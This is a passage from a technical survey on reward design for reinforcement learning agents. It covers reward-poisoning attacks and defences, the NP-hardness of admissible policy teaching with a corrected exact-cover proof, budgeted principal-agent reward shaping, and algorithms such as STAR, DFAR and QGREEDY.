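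This procedure relies on the agent responding honestly to each offer. An agent that expects better offers later might pretend to be hard to persuade. Zhang and Parkes report that a simple teaching rule still works on such an agent if the agent is patient enough and the available rewards are sufficient to induce the target policy.

### Agents that learn while the rewards change

The smallest change to the rewards can require constant intervention to maintain. In the two-state example, the change of size 2 raises the moving reward from 0 to 1, so an attacker who alters rewards as the agent receives them must add 1 at every step for as long as the agent behaves as intended. Leaving the moving reward at 0 and cutting the staying reward to −1 is a larger change, of size √8 (about 2.83), but the attacker no longer has to alter any rewards once the agent stops staying.

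Rakhsha and colleagues show that the best change of this second kind needs no solver. Write π†{s;a} for the neighbour that takes action a in state s. The attacker lowers the reward for each non-target action by

$$\chi(s,a)=\max\left\{0,\;\frac{\rho^{\pi^\dagger\{s;a\}}-\rho^{\pi^\dagger}+\varepsilon}{\mu^{\pi^\dagger\{s;a\}}(s)}\right\}$$

The numerator is the neighbour's advantage plus the required margin, and the denominator is the frequency with which the neighbour visits s. If a learner's average loss relative to the best policy shrinks to zero, so do the attacker's average cost and the share of non-target actions. Simulations on a four-state chain agree with this, while the changes with the lowest theoretical cost made the total cost grow in proportion to time.

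In *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020) limit how much the attacker can change the reward at each step, instead of limiting the total change. Their agent uses Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated Q-values and updates one entry after each step. They derive a limit below which the attack must fail and a higher one above which it can succeed. For the two-state example, these are 0.05 and 0.95. A limit of 0.51 is already enough in that example, because the attack can succeed by cutting the reward for staying by 0.51 and raising the reward for moving by 0.51.

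If the reward change depends only on the current state and action, the attack can be slow, because the attacker may have to wait for the agent to explore everything by chance. This can take a number of steps exponential in the number of states. Changes that also depend on the agent's current estimates can succeed in polynomially many steps, but only if the attacker cares about very few states and can make large enough changes. Zhang and colleagues conclude from the thresholds that rewards are harder to poison if the best action in each state beats the second-best by a lot.

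### Defending against a change of rewards

An agent that suspects tampering can exploit the attacker's preference for small changes. *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) assumes that the agent sees only the poisoned rewards but knows the margin and knows that the attacker made the smallest possible change. Such an attacker has no reason to push any rival further down than necessary. The agent therefore learns nothing about the attack from a neighbour that trails the target by more than the margin, but one that trails by exactly the margin may originally have been better.

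For example, the delivery robot from the first section has original rewards of 10 for the garden, 7 for the road and 4 for the canal. The smallest change that makes the road win by 1 is to set them to 8, 9 and 4. The robot sees that the road beats the garden by exactly 1 and concludes that the true rewards are 8 + α for the garden, 9 − α for the road and 4 for the canal, for some unknown α ≥ 0. If it chooses the garden and the road with probability one half each, α cancels out and it earns 8.5 on average, whatever α is. Always taking the road would earn it only 7.

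In general, the defence maximises the poisoned reward over policies whose value cannot be lowered by any correction of this kind. This is another linear program, and it guarantees that the chosen policy's true value is at least its value under the poisoned rewards. In a four-state test, the target policy had a true value of −0.42, the defence's policy 0.03 and the best policy 0.34. (The caption labels −0.42 as the target's poisoned value, but the comparison only makes sense if it is the true value.) The defence does not always help, and in some environments its worst case is worse than adopting the target policy. It also depends on the attacker having minimised exactly the objective that the agent assumes.

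Such defences can also work against a well-meaning designer. The robot's designer changed the rewards to keep it out of the garden, but the defence sends it there on half its trips. Changing rewards to teach an agent is mathematically the same as changing them to attack it, so an agent built to resist attackers will also resist teachers unless it has some other way to tell them apart.

### Where the easy case ends

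Changing the transitions instead of the rewards is harder. The visit frequencies become unknowns, and the constraints multiply them by the unknown transition probabilities, so the problem is no longer convex in general. This suggests that the problem is hard but doesn't prove it NP-hard. It may also have no solution. If all rewards are equal, for example, every policy earns the same wherever its actions lead. In Rakhsha and colleagues' tests with 100 states, solving for rewards took 0.83 seconds, and an approximate method for transitions took 157 seconds. The problem becomes convex again if the attacker leaves the transitions of the target's own actions alone, and this version took 1.17 seconds. *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) extends the framework to changing rewards and transitions together, which required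 smaller changes overall in its experiments.

A different obstacle in large environments is that the designer can't set each reward separately. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studies environments in which each reward is a weighted sum of a few features of the state and action. Suppose the reward equals a single feature, whose value is 0.5 for the target action and 0.9 for a rival. Leaving the target's reward at 0.5 fixes the weight at 1, so the rival's reward stays at 0.9. A convex quadratic program finds the largest margin by which an attacker can make the target better than its rivals without changing the target's own rewards. If this margin is positive, the total poisoning required grows more slowly than the number of episodes. If not, the attacker must keep poisoning at a steady rate, even against a standard learning algorithm with no defences.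 When Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues applied this test to learned approximations of more realistic environments, those it classed as robust were markedly harder to poison. However, the theorem covers only the approximations, not the environments themselves.

A target policy that never visits some states also complicates the programme. The designer doesn't need to reward any particular action in those states, but the agent's behaviour there affects how often a straying agent returns to the state where it strayed, and the required margin in value depends on that frequency. Banihashem and colleagues, in their work on admissible policies, assume the lowest possible frequency and replace each unknown maximum in the unvisited states with linear inequalities. The resulting convex programme has a solution that always forces the target policy but may change the rewards more than necessary. The excess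 is at most the size of the vector of required Q-value margins. For example, suppose the target visits ten states with two alternative actions in each, ε is 0.1 and no relevant frequency is below 0.05. Each margin is then at most 2, and the excess is at most 2√20, or about 8.9. That could be large compared with the smallest change that would work, but the bound shrinks in proportion to ε.

With several agents, a change meant for one can affect the others. *Multiagent Policy Teaching*, by Dufton and Larson, extends policy teaching to agents that share an environment and all experience any change the designer makes. *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies an attacker who can't alter the rewards and can only change how a second agent behaves. That behaviour affects both what the first agent earns and where its actions lead. A change that makes the first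 agent adopt the target policy may not exist. If one does, its size must be at least proportional to the target policy's original disadvantage.

All of this takes the target policy as given. Zhang and Parkes proved that choosing the best target under a limited budget is NP-hard. Accepting any of several policies complicates the problem even without a budget. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues can handle a set of targets that all visit the same states, but when the targets visit different states, they have to solve a separate programme for each target.

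If several actions are acceptable in a single state, the requirement contains an "or", like the one in the first section. Zhang and colleagues' work on Q-learning shows why linear constraints can't express it. Suppose an agent has three actions and the first two are acceptable. Q-values of (2, 0, 1) make an acceptable action the best, and so do Q-values of (0, 2, 1). With linear constraints, the average of any two solutions is also a solution, but the average here is (1, 1, 1), which leaves the unacceptable action tied for best. If the designer picks one of the two acceptable actions as the target, the constraints are linear again.

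## Excluding unwanted policies at the lowest cost

A designer who accepts many policies can force any one of them with the convex programme from the previous section. This keeps the agent away from every forbidden action, but a badly chosen target policy can have a far higher cost than necessary. To find the lowest-cost change, the designer may have to choose among billions of acceptable targets. Banihashem and colleagues proved that even roughly approximating the lowest-cost change is NP-hard.

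### Admissible policy teaching

Their name for the problem is admissible policy teaching. Write R̄ for the original rewards and R for the new ones. The designer solves

$$\begin{aligned}
\min_{R}\,\max_{\pi}\quad & \lVert \bar R-R\rVert_2-\lambda\,\rho^{\pi,\bar R}\\
\text{subject to}\quad & \mathrm{OPT}^{\varepsilon}(R)\subseteq\Pi^{\text{adm}}\\
& \pi\in\mathrm{OPT}^{\varepsilon}(R)
\end{aligned}$$

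OPT^ε(R) contains every deterministic policy whose value under the new rewards is less than ε below the best, and Π^adm contains the admissible policies. The first term of the objective is the Euclidean size of the change. The second is the agent's performance under the *original* rewards, weighted by λ ≥ 0. The maximum over π makes the designer plan for the near-optimal policy that performs worst. With λ = 0 the designer only looks for the smallest change, and the hardness proof needs only this case.

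A policy that is worse than the best by exactly ε does not count as near-optimal. This guarantees that a smallest sufficient change exists whenever there is an admissible policy. For the delivery robot, the smallest change sets the garden to 8 and the road to 9, a gap of exactly 1. If the robot might still choose the garden at that gap, the designer would need a gap slightly above 1, and for every change that worked, a slightly smaller one would also work.

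Admissibility depends only on the states a policy visits, so the designer can deal with a forbidden exit inside a park either by making another exit from the same junction more attractive or by keeping the robot out of the park.

In the town with 30 junctions, the second option can make even more policies admissible than the 2³⁰ that use only permitted exits.

Suppose the designer picks one admissible policy and requires it to beat every inadmissible policy by at least ε. Each comparison is linear in the rewards, so the rewards that meet this requirement form a convex set. A reward function solves the whole problem if it lies in the set for at least one admissible policy. The designer must therefore find the nearest point in a union of convex sets. The robot at the depot has only two such sets, one for each permitted route, but the town may have one for every admissible policy.

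### How close an algorithm can get

Write |S| for the number of states and |A| for the number of actions. Theorem 1 of Banihashem and colleagues covers the case λ = 0. For every constant p strictly between 0 and 1, it is NP-hard to distinguish between

- instances in which the smallest change is at most ξ, and
- instances in which the smallest change is larger than

$$\xi\cdot\sqrt{(|S|\cdot|A|)^{1-p}}$$

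This remains true if ε and γ are fixed in advance, at any values with ε > 0 and 0 < γ < 1.

A polynomial-time algorithm that always came within this factor of the smallest change could distinguish the two kinds of instance, so no such algorithm exists unless P equals NP. With 2,500 states and four actions, the factor is 10 for p = 0.5 and about 63 for p = 0.1, and it approaches 100 as p approaches 0. These numbers only illustrate how the factor grows, because the theorem is about the worst case.

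### The reduction from exact cover

The proof starts from exact cover by 3-sets, an NP-complete problem. Given l sets, each containing three of 3k elements, the problem is to decide whether some k of the sets together contain every element. These k sets cannot overlap. For example, if the elements are the numbers 1 to 6 and the sets are {1,2,3}, {4,5,6} and {2,3,4}, then k = 2 and l = 3. The answer is yes, because {1,2,3} and {4,5,6} together contain all six elements.

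The translated environment has these parts:

- **Set states.** Each set has a state with a single action, whose reward is 0. After this action the agent moves to a final state and stays there, earning nothing.
- **Element states.** Each element has a state with one permitted action for every set that contains it, leading to that set's state. A forbidden action leads to a dead end worth 0.
- **An extra state.** Its only permitted action leads to another dead end. Its forbidden action leads to one of the set states at random, with equal probability.
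- **A start state.** It sends the agent to one of the element states or the extra state at random.

(The published description sends the agent from the final state back to the start, but the calculations in the proof need it to stay.)

Suppose the start state can lead to m different states. Every policy visits each of them with the same frequency, γ(1 − γ)/m. For a forbidden action to cost the agent at least ε in overall value, the best permitted action in that state must therefore lead by at least

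$$L=\frac{m\,\varepsilon}{\gamma(1-\gamma)}$$

Forbidden actions have a reward of 0. The permitted actions start with rewards of

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{element states:}\quad & L+\frac{\gamma}{8l}-\gamma\\
\text{extra state:}\quad & L+\frac{\gamma}{8l}+\frac{\gamma k}{l}
\end{aligned}$$

Now let w_j be the reward in the state for set j after the designer's changes. The agent collects it one step later, so it adds γw_j to the value of an action that leads there. If the designer changes nothing else, the required leads reduce to two conditions:

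$$\begin{aligned}
\text{element } i:\quad & w_j\ge 1-\frac{1}{8l}\ \text{ for some set } j \text{ containing } i\\
\text{extra state}:\quad & \sum_j w_j\le k+\frac18
\end{aligned}$$

In the example, every element must belong to a set with a reward of at least 23/24, and the three set rewards must not add up to more than 2.125. Raising the rewards for {1,2,3} and {4,5,6} from 0 to 1 meets both conditions, at a cost of √2, or about 1.41. If the reward for {2,3,4} were also raised to 1, covering elements 1 and 5 would still require high rewards for the other two sets. The total would then be close to 3, which is over the limit, and the agent would be drawn to the forbidden action in the extra state. In general, an exact cover gives a solution that costs √k, which is the value of ξ.

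If {3,5,6} replaces {4,5,6}, no exact cover exists. Element 1 appears only in {1,2,3}, element 4 only in {2,3,4} and element 5 only in {3,5,6}, so all three sets need a reward of at least 23/24. The total is then at least 2.875, which exceeds the limit. However, the designer can still raise the reward of the permitted action in the extra state at low cost.

The last part of the construction makes this expensive. It creates N copies of the element states, the extra state and the dead ends, but keeps a single copy of each set state. Raising one set reward then helps all N copies at once, while the designer has to make any other repair separately in each copy. If there is no exact cover, some state in every copy falls short by at least γ/(8l). Three rewards besides the set rewards enter into that state's comparison, so the squared changes in each copy add up to at least (γ/(8l))²/3. The total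 cost is at least

$$\frac{\gamma}{8l}\sqrt{\frac N3}$$

and a large enough N pushes this beyond any factor the theorem allows. For a fixed p, the necessary N is polynomial in the size of the original problem. It is still enormous. For the six-element examples, with γ = 0.9 and p = 0.5, the formula in the proof gives about 3.3 billion copies. The smallest change is then at most 1.42 if an exact cover exists, and more than 1,099 for the collection with {3,5,6}.

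The square root comes from the Euclidean measure of cost, under which a change of size c in each of N copies has a cost of c√N. If cost were instead the largest change to any single reward, the copies would not increase it, so this proof does not cover that case.

The theorem also compares reward changes with each other, not with the original rewards. With ε = 0.1, the permitted actions in the six-element examples have original rewards of about 25 billion, because the agent visits each state so rarely that only a huge advantage in reward makes a difference of 0.1 overall. When no exact cover exists, the designer can raise all three set rewards by 1 and the extra state's permitted reward by about 0.26 in every copy. This costs about 15,000 in total, less than a millionth of a single original reward. The problem would therefore be easy in this environment if the designer only needed the change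 to be small relative to the rewards.

### A gap in the proof and how to close it

The published proof omits the case in which the designer *lowers* some of the set rewards. Add the set {2,3,5} to the collection {1,2,3}, {2,3,4} and {3,5,6}. There is still no exact cover, because all four sets contain element 3. If the designer sets the reward for {2,3,5} to −1 and the other three to 1, every element state meets its condition. The rewards total only 2, so the extra state meets its condition too. This change costs √4 = 2, but according to the published argument it should cost more than 1,600 when γ = 0.9 and p = 0.5.

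The faulty step is the inference that if more than k sets have rewards close to 1, the total must be at least k + ½. This holds only if the other set rewards are not negative.

The theorem still holds, because adding a guard state to the environment for each set closes the gap. Each guard has N copies, like the other states. Its permitted action leads to the set's state and has a reward of L + γ/(8l), and its forbidden action leads to a dead end. The guard meets its condition only if w_j ≥ −1/(8l), so all the negative rewards together can offset at most 1/8. Covering the elements with k + 1 or more sets then brings the total to at least k + 7/8, which is again over the limit. When an exact cover exists, no set reward needs to be negative, so the guards don't increase the total. The extra states only require a somewhat larger N.

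### Why the choice of target is hard

In this problem, several admissible policies may remain near-optimal. In the example with an exact cover, an agent in the state for element 2 can go to {2,3,4} instead of {1,2,3} and lose almost nothing, which is acceptable because both actions are permitted. Banihashem and colleagues also study a stricter version, in which the designer picks one admissible policy and makes it outperform, by at least ε, every policy that behaves differently. They prove that this version is hard to approximate within the same factor. Their proof uses the same construction, so it needs the same repair. The difficulty lies in choosing the target policy, because the convex programme is easy to solve once the target is fixed.

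An exact solution to the stricter version would also solve the original problem, at an extra cost of at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\mu_{\min}}\sqrt{|S|\cdot|A|}$$

where μ_min is the lowest positive frequency with which any deterministic policy visits any state. That guarantee is worth little in the exact-cover environments, where μ_min is tiny.

Savas, Gupta and Topcu (2020), in *On the Complexity of Sequential Incentive Design*, consider a principal who pays an agent to reach a set of target states with the highest possible probability. Even when many policies achieve this, the principal can compute the cheapest payments in polynomial time if it knows the agent's rewards. The agent looks only at its immediate reward, so the price of an action is the amount by which the best alternative's reward exceeds that action's, plus a tiny bonus to break the tie. This price doesn't depend on what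 the principal does in other states. The principal can therefore treat the prices as ordinary costs and find the cheapest policy that reaches the targets with the highest possible probability.

In the exact-cover environment, by contrast, the reward change needed to steer the agent in one state depends on the choices made in other states. Once the designer has raised the reward for {1,2,3}, that change serves elements 1, 2 and 3 without any further increase. The designer has to find a combination of choices that share as many reward changes as possible, which is a covering problem.

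### A limited budget

*Principal-Agent Reward Shaping in MDPs* (Ben-Porat, Mansour and colleagues, 2024) studies a different problem, in which the principal has a limited budget and forbids no behaviour. The principal and the agent have separate reward functions, R^P and R^A. The principal offers non-negative bonuses R^B(s,a) that add up to at most B over all states and actions. The agent then chooses a deterministic policy that maximises R^A + R^B over a fixed number of steps. The principal's aim is to choose bonuses that maximise the value of that policy under R^P.

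Suppose a city sends a courier to one of three districts each day, at random. In each district the courier can take a noisy route, worth 0 to both sides, or a quiet one, which costs the courier some effort and benefits the city:

| District | Cost to the courier | Value to the city |
|---|---|---|
| Harbour | 6 | 9 |
| Old town | 5 | 7 |
| Station | 5 | 7 |

The courier takes the quiet route in a district if the bonus there at least covers the cost. With a budget of 10, the city's best plan is to pay 5 in the old town and 5 at the station, for an average value of (7 + 7)/3, or about 4.67 per day. The harbour offers the most value per unit of cost, but if the city paid for it first, it would have only 4 left, too little for either of the other districts, and its average would be 3.

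This is the knapsack problem, with the bonuses as weights and the budget as the weight limit. Ben-Porat and colleagues prove that finding the best bonuses is NP-hard by turning any knapsack problem into such an environment, with one district for each item. Savas and colleagues trace the use of a knapsack reduction for this kind of problem to Zhang and Parkes (2008).

The budget limits the total bonuses the city offers, not the amount the courier collects, which is at most one bonus a day. Limiting the average payment instead would not make the example easier, because the average is a third of the total offered and the city would face the same choice with a limit of 10/3.

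The problem can be hard even when nothing in the environment is random. If every action has only one possible outcome, each policy is a path, and a principal with budget B can induce any path that is worth at most B less to the agent than its favourite. In one example from Ben-Porat and colleagues, the agent's favourite path is worth 8 to the agent and 2 to the principal. Another is worth 7 and 3.5, and a third is worth 6 and 5. With a budget of 1, the principal can induce the second path but not the third, so the most it can get is 3.5. When there are only a few paths, the principal can compare them all, as it can in a deterministic tree, which has one path for each endpoint. But if paths can split and rejoin, there may be exponentially many, and finding the best one within budget is NP-hard, by a reduction from the shortest-path problem with a weight limit.

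### Ties when the budget runs out

The city's best plan relies on the courier breaking ties in the city's favour. A bonus of 5 leaves the courier indifferent in both districts, and Ben-Porat and colleagues assume that an indifferent agent does what the principal prefers. If the courier did the opposite, the city would have to pay slightly more than 5 in each district, which would exceed its budget. The best it could do is pay for the harbour alone, and its average would fall from 4.67 to 3. With a budget of 10.01, it would get 4.67 again. Ben-Porat and colleagues show that, in environments without cycles, an arbitrarily small addition to the budget is enough to break such ties.

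Wu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes*, study reward design with a fixed budget. Their main application is a defender who places decoys in a computer network to mislead an attacker, with bonuses attached to states. They show that it may be impossible to give the attacker a unique best response, even in common cases. But the defender doesn't need one as long as all of the attacker's best responses serve the defender equally well. Wu and colleagues prove that if the defender can achieve the best payoff with some budget left over when the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour, the defender can secure that payoff however the attacker breaks ties. The city does not meet this condition at a budget of exactly 10.

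### Which policy to aim for and which deviations to pay for

In admissible policy teaching, the designer has to exclude every forbidden action, and the difficulty is choosing which acceptable policy to aim for. In the budget problem, the principal knows what it would like the agent to do and what each improvement costs, but it can't afford every improvement, so it has to choose which deviations to pay to prevent.

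The knapsack difficulty disappears if the city insists on quiet routes everywhere, because it then only has to check whether its budget covers the total payment of 6 + 5 + 5 = 16. The knapsack reduction is therefore relevant to designers who settle for excluding only some unwanted behaviour. The exact-cover reduction applies even to a designer with unlimited funds who wants to exclude all unwanted behaviour as cheaply as possible.

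Neither result shows that no suitable reward exists. When there is no exact cover, the designer can still make the necessary changes in every copy, and a city with a budget of 16 can get the quiet route in all three districts. Ben-Porat and colleagues note that a principal with unlimited funds can induce any policy.

### Related hardness results

The knapsack problem has an approximation scheme, so the knapsack reduction leaves open whether a principal can always get close to the best outcome. *Contracting With a Reinforcement Learning Agent by Playing Trick or Treat* (2024) gives a negative answer for a related problem, in which the principal offers payments that depend on the agent's current state and the time step. For some constant δ > 0, computing payments that achieve at least 1 − δ of the best possible value is NP-hard, even if the interaction lasts only three steps. The proof again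 starts from a covering problem, which asks for the fewest points in a network such that every link touches a chosen point.

*Sequential Contract Design for Budgeted Crowdsourcing* (2026) combines a budget with several agents who act one after another. Finding the principal's best adaptive policy is NP-hard even for two agents with two actions each. With many agents, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any constant fraction of the best value unless P equals NP, even if the agents are identical.

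Not knowing the agent's rewards also makes the problem harder. Savas and colleagues study a principal that knows only that the agent's reward function is on a finite list, and that wants to minimise its worst-case expected payments. If its offers can depend on everything that has happened so far, the problem is PSPACE-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, including every problem in NP. If the offers can depend only on the current state and action, the problem is NP-complete, even when every action's outcome is certain. This restriction makes the computation easier but may force the principal to pay more.

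The most extreme result concerns an agent that gives too much weight to immediate costs. *Motivating Time-Inconsistent Agents* (2016) considers a designer who places rewards along a network of tasks to keep the agent going until it reaches the goal, and who wants it to collect as little as possible. Sometimes the agent reaches the goal without collecting anything, because it sets out towards a reward and then changes its plans. Deciding whether the designer can achieve this is NP-complete. Accepting a total within some factor of the minimum does not help when the minimum is zero, since any multiple of zero is still zero.

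## Environments in which good rewards can be computed

The exact-cover proof relies on an environment in which raising one reward can change what the agent does in many states. When this is impossible, the designer can often compute optimal or near-optimal rewards quickly.

### Actions that do not affect later states

Banihashem and colleagues study environments in which the agent's actions don't affect the probabilities of the next state. A website that chooses a banner for each visitor is an example, as long as the banner doesn't affect who visits next. An action then changes only the immediate reward, and the frequency μ(s) with which the agent visits a state s is the same under every policy. The designer can therefore treat each state separately.

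Write R̄ for the original rewards, a\* for the permitted action with the highest original reward in state s, and g = ε/μ(s) for the lead that a\* needs there. The designer first finds the threshold x that solves

$$\sum_{a\ne a^*}\big[\bar R(s,a)-x\big]^+ = x+g-\bar R(s,a^*)$$

where [z]⁺ means z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The designer then cuts every other reward above x down to x, and sets the reward for a\* to x + g.

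The left side is the total amount cut from the other actions, and the right side is the amount added to a\*. Raising x slightly makes the addition larger and the cuts smaller. The sum of the squared changes is lowest where the two sides are equal.

Suppose a forbidden action earns 10, two permitted actions earn 6 and 2, and the required lead is 1. The equation becomes 10 − x = x + 1 − 6, so x = 7.5. The forbidden action drops to 7.5, the best permitted action rises to 8.5, and the other permitted action stays at 2. This change has size √(2.5² + 2.5²), or about 3.54. Making the action that earns 2 the highest-earning one instead would take a change of about 6.38. If there were two forbidden actions that earned 10, the designer would cut each by 1.67 and raise the best permitted action by 3.33.

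Banihashem and colleagues prove that promoting the permitted action that performs best under the original rewards always requires the smallest change to those rewards. The designer therefore never has to choose between a small change and good performance. With 30 states and two permitted actions in each, the designer solves 30 short equations instead of comparing 2³⁰ target policies. States that the agent rarely visits still require large changes, because the required lead is ε/μ(s), where μ(s) is the frequency of visits to state s. If ε is 0.1, the lead is 1 in a state with frequency 0.1 and 10 in a state with frequency 0.01.

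The formula solves the stricter version of the problem, in which one policy must outperform every policy that behaves differently, so it can change rewards unnecessarily. If two permitted actions each earn 6 and the only forbidden action earns 2, no change is needed, but the formula still moves the permitted rewards to 6.5 and 5.5. A designer who only wants the smallest change that excludes the forbidden actions can avoid this by leaving the other permitted actions out of the sum.

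### Trees with random outcomes

In a tree, actions do affect later states, but only one state leads directly to any given state, so routes that split never meet again. Ben-Porat and colleagues use this structure for the budget problem. Finding an exact solution is still NP-hard, because the courier example that encodes the knapsack problem is a small tree. Their algorithm, STAR, avoids this difficulty by going slightly over budget.

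STAR relies on the observation that a bonus just large enough to make the agent willing to take an action leaves the agent no better off. Suppose an agent can go north, which is worth 8 to it, or south, where it can take a noisy route worth 6 or a quiet one worth 4. A bonus of 2 makes the agent willing to take the quiet route, but going south is still worth only 6 to it. The principal must therefore offer another 2 to get it to go south, the same amount as if the agent took the noisy route.

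If the principal never pays more than necessary, the agent's value in every state is the same as it would be without bonuses. The bonus needed to induce an action is the amount by which its original Q-value falls short of that of the agent's favourite action. This bonus doesn't depend on what the principal pays for further down the tree.

Giving a larger bonus than necessary further down the tree wouldn't help either. An extra bonus of 1 in a state reduces the bonus needed for an action that leads there by at most 1, and by less if the action leads there only some of the time. If two different states led there, the same extra bonus could reduce the bonus needed in each by 1. This happens in the exact-cover environment but can't happen in a tree, where each state has only one parent.

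STAR divides the budget into small units of size η and works from the ends of the tree back to the start:

1. In each state, it computes the price of every action.
2. For every action and every possible budget, it subtracts the price and finds the best way to divide the rest among the states that the action can lead to.
3. It records the best action for each budget.
4. At the start, it looks up the full budget and traces the recorded choices back down the tree.

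For the courier, the harbour is worth 9 to the city if the harbour's budget is at least 6, and 0 otherwise. The old town and the station are each worth 7 with a budget of at least 5, and 0 otherwise. At the depot, STAR compares the ways to divide a budget of 10 and finds the best plan, which gives 5 each to the old town and the station.

If STAR may spend B + η|S|, it does at least as well as the best plan with a budget of B. Its running time is at most proportional to |A||S|k(B/η)³, where k is the largest number of states that can follow a single state. If the overrun is limited to a fraction α of the budget, this bound becomes |A||S|k(|S|/α)³. With 100 states, four actions, k = 3 and an overrun of 10%, that is about 1.2 trillion steps, and cutting the overrun to 1% multiplies it by a thousand. The bound is polynomial, but it guarantees a practical running time only for small trees.

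Ben-Porat and colleagues also consider an agent that will give up a small amount of its own reward to please the principal. The principal then doesn't need to exceed the budget. In admissible policy teaching, by contrast, an agent's willingness to accept slightly less reward hurts the designer.

Excluding every forbidden action is easier than spending a fixed budget well, if the aim is to minimise the total of the bonuses and the agent is perfectly optimal. The bonus needed for one action doesn't depend on the bonuses needed for others, so the designer can work back from the ends of the tree and choose, in each state, the permitted action that needs the smallest total bonus, counting its own and those below it. Apart from tiny bonuses to break ties, this gives the exact minimum. Additivity also helps in contract theory, where *Combinatorial Contract Design* (2025) reports an approximation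 scheme for budgeted contracts with several agents whose contributions add up.

### Deterministic environments with a finite horizon

STAR fails if separate routes can lead to the same state, because it may assign that state two different budgets. Ben-Porat and colleagues' second algorithm, DFAR, allows this but requires every action to have only one possible outcome and the number of steps, H, to be fixed.

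The total bonus a path needs is then the amount by which its reward falls short of that of the agent's favourite path. This is not true when outcomes are random. For example, the quiet route at the harbour needs a bonus of 6, but taking it lowers the courier's average reward by only 2, because the courier goes to the harbour one day in three.

DFAR can therefore ignore the bonuses until the end. For each state, it lists the pairs of total rewards that the agent and the principal can collect from there onwards. It starts from the final states, where the only pair is (0, 0), and works backwards, adding each action's rewards to the pairs of the state that the action leads to. It then drops every pair for which another pair is at least as good for both sides and better for one. This is safe because whatever happens before the agent reaches the state adds the same amounts to both pairs.

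The pairs that remain form the Pareto frontier. In the earlier example with three paths, the pairs are (8, 2), (7, 3.5) and (6, 5), with the agent's reward first. All three stay on the list, but DFAR would drop a fourth path worth (6.5, 3). DFAR then picks (7, 3.5), the best pair that a budget of 1 allows.

The frontier can still be exponentially long. DFAR keeps it short by rounding all rewards, which lie between 0 and 1, to multiples of η. The agent's total then has only about H/η possible values, and the frontier contains at most one pair for each. If no state can recur, the running time is at most proportional to

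$$\frac{|S||A|H}{\eta}\log\frac{|A|H}{\eta}$$

If states can recur, DFAR treats the same state at different times as different states, which multiplies the time by roughly H.

DFAR finds the exact optimum if all rewards are multiples of η. Otherwise, it needs a budget of B + Hη and comes within Hη of the best result for a budget of B. With five steps and η = 0.01, the extra budget and the shortfall are each at most 0.05. Ben-Porat and colleagues tested DFAR on 10,000 random environments with five steps and ten actions in each state, small enough to check every path. On average, DFAR did better than its guarantee and came closer to the true optimum as η shrank.

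The exclusion problem is again easier if the designer measures the total size of the bonuses and the agent always starts in the same state. The designer deletes the forbidden actions and finds the agent's favourite among the remaining paths. The lowest possible bonus total equals the shortfall of that path.

### One penalty for all unsafe states

Some designers only need to keep the agent out of certain unsafe states and are willing to use the same penalty for all of them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) derives a sufficient penalty for environments with deterministic transitions. An agent that enters an unsafe state stays there and receives a penalty of C at every step. All other rewards lie between r_min and r_max, and every unsafe action leads to an unsafe state within H\* steps.

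After an unsafe action, the agent earns at most r_max in each of the next H\* steps and then loses C forever. A safe action lets it earn at least r_min forever. Comparing the two discounted sums shows that safe actions are better if

$$C>\frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H^*}}-r_{\max}$$

With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.9 and H\* = 10, any penalty above about 1.87 is enough. The designer needs to know the range of the rewards and the longest delay before the harm occurs, but doesn't have to compare any policies.

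*ROSARL* (2023) looks for the smallest penalty that makes optimal policies minimise the probability of reaching an unsafe state, whatever the task rewards. The size of this penalty depends on how well the agent can control where it goes and how long it takes to move between parts of the environment. A smaller penalty may leave unsafe behaviour attractive, while a much larger one slows down learning. Neither method looks for the smallest overall change to the reward function, which might treat each unsafe state differently.

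### Searching when there is no helpful structure

For general environments, Banihashem and colleagues replace the original problem with the stricter version, which they call the surrogate problem. The designer can then search over admissible policies, using the convex programme for a fixed target to approximate the cost of each one.

The earlier bound on the surrogate's extra cost is (ε/μ_min)√(|S||A|), where μ_min is again the lowest positive visit frequency. The proof starts with the best reward function for the original problem and a policy that is optimal under it. Subtracting ε/μ_min from the reward for every other action in the states this policy visits makes the policy score at least ε higher than any policy that behaves differently. This changes at most |S||A| rewards, each by ε/μ_min, which gives the bound. With 25 states, four actions, ε = 0.1 and μ_min = 0.01, the bound is 100,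 which is too large to be useful to a designer whose changes have a size of about 5.

One simple method is to force the admissible policy that performs best under the original rewards. This policy is easy to find, but forcing it may require large changes to the rewards. A second method, QGREEDY, looks for a policy that can be forced with small changes. For each state, it computes how much Q-value the agent would lose by taking the best permitted action instead of the best action overall. It records the largest loss, then tries to avoid the state where it occurs by deleting every action that might lead there, and then every state that has no actions left. It repeats this until it has to delete a starting state, and returns the policy with the smallest recorded loss.

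Suppose the best permitted exit from a park loses 5 and the best way to avoid the park loses 2. QGREEDY records 5, deletes the park and then records 2. It is fast because it uses only the loss in the worst state and doesn't have to trade off losses across states. The true cost depends on several states, so the recorded loss only roughly approximates it. With 25 states, γ = 0.9 and λ = 0, the surrogate's lowest cost is at least 0.05 times the recorded loss and at most 5 times it, plus the same additive term of up to (ε/μ_min)√(|S||A|).

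Banihashem and colleagues' main algorithm, CONSTRAIN&OPTIMIZE, is a local search that takes both performance and cost into account:

1. Start with the best-performing admissible policy and compute the cost of forcing it.
2. Pick a state that the policy visits, beginning with those where its action loses the most Q-value, and temporarily forbid that action.
3. Find the best-performing policy that remains, and compute the cost of forcing it.
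4. If the objective improves, adopt the new policy and make the ban permanent. Otherwise, lift the ban and try the next state.
5. Stop when no single ban helps.

The search always ends, since every improvement shortens the list of permitted actions. The result is never worse than the starting policy, but it may not be the best possible one, because an improvement may require banning two actions at once.

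The three methods were compared on small grids, with γ = 0.9, λ = 1 and ε = 0.1. The objective is the size of the reward change minus the agent's performance under the original rewards, so lower is better.

| Grid | Best-performing admissible policy | QGREEDY | Local search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff | 1.59 | 3.93 | 1.59 |
| Action hacking | 14.96 | 5.00 | 3.82 |
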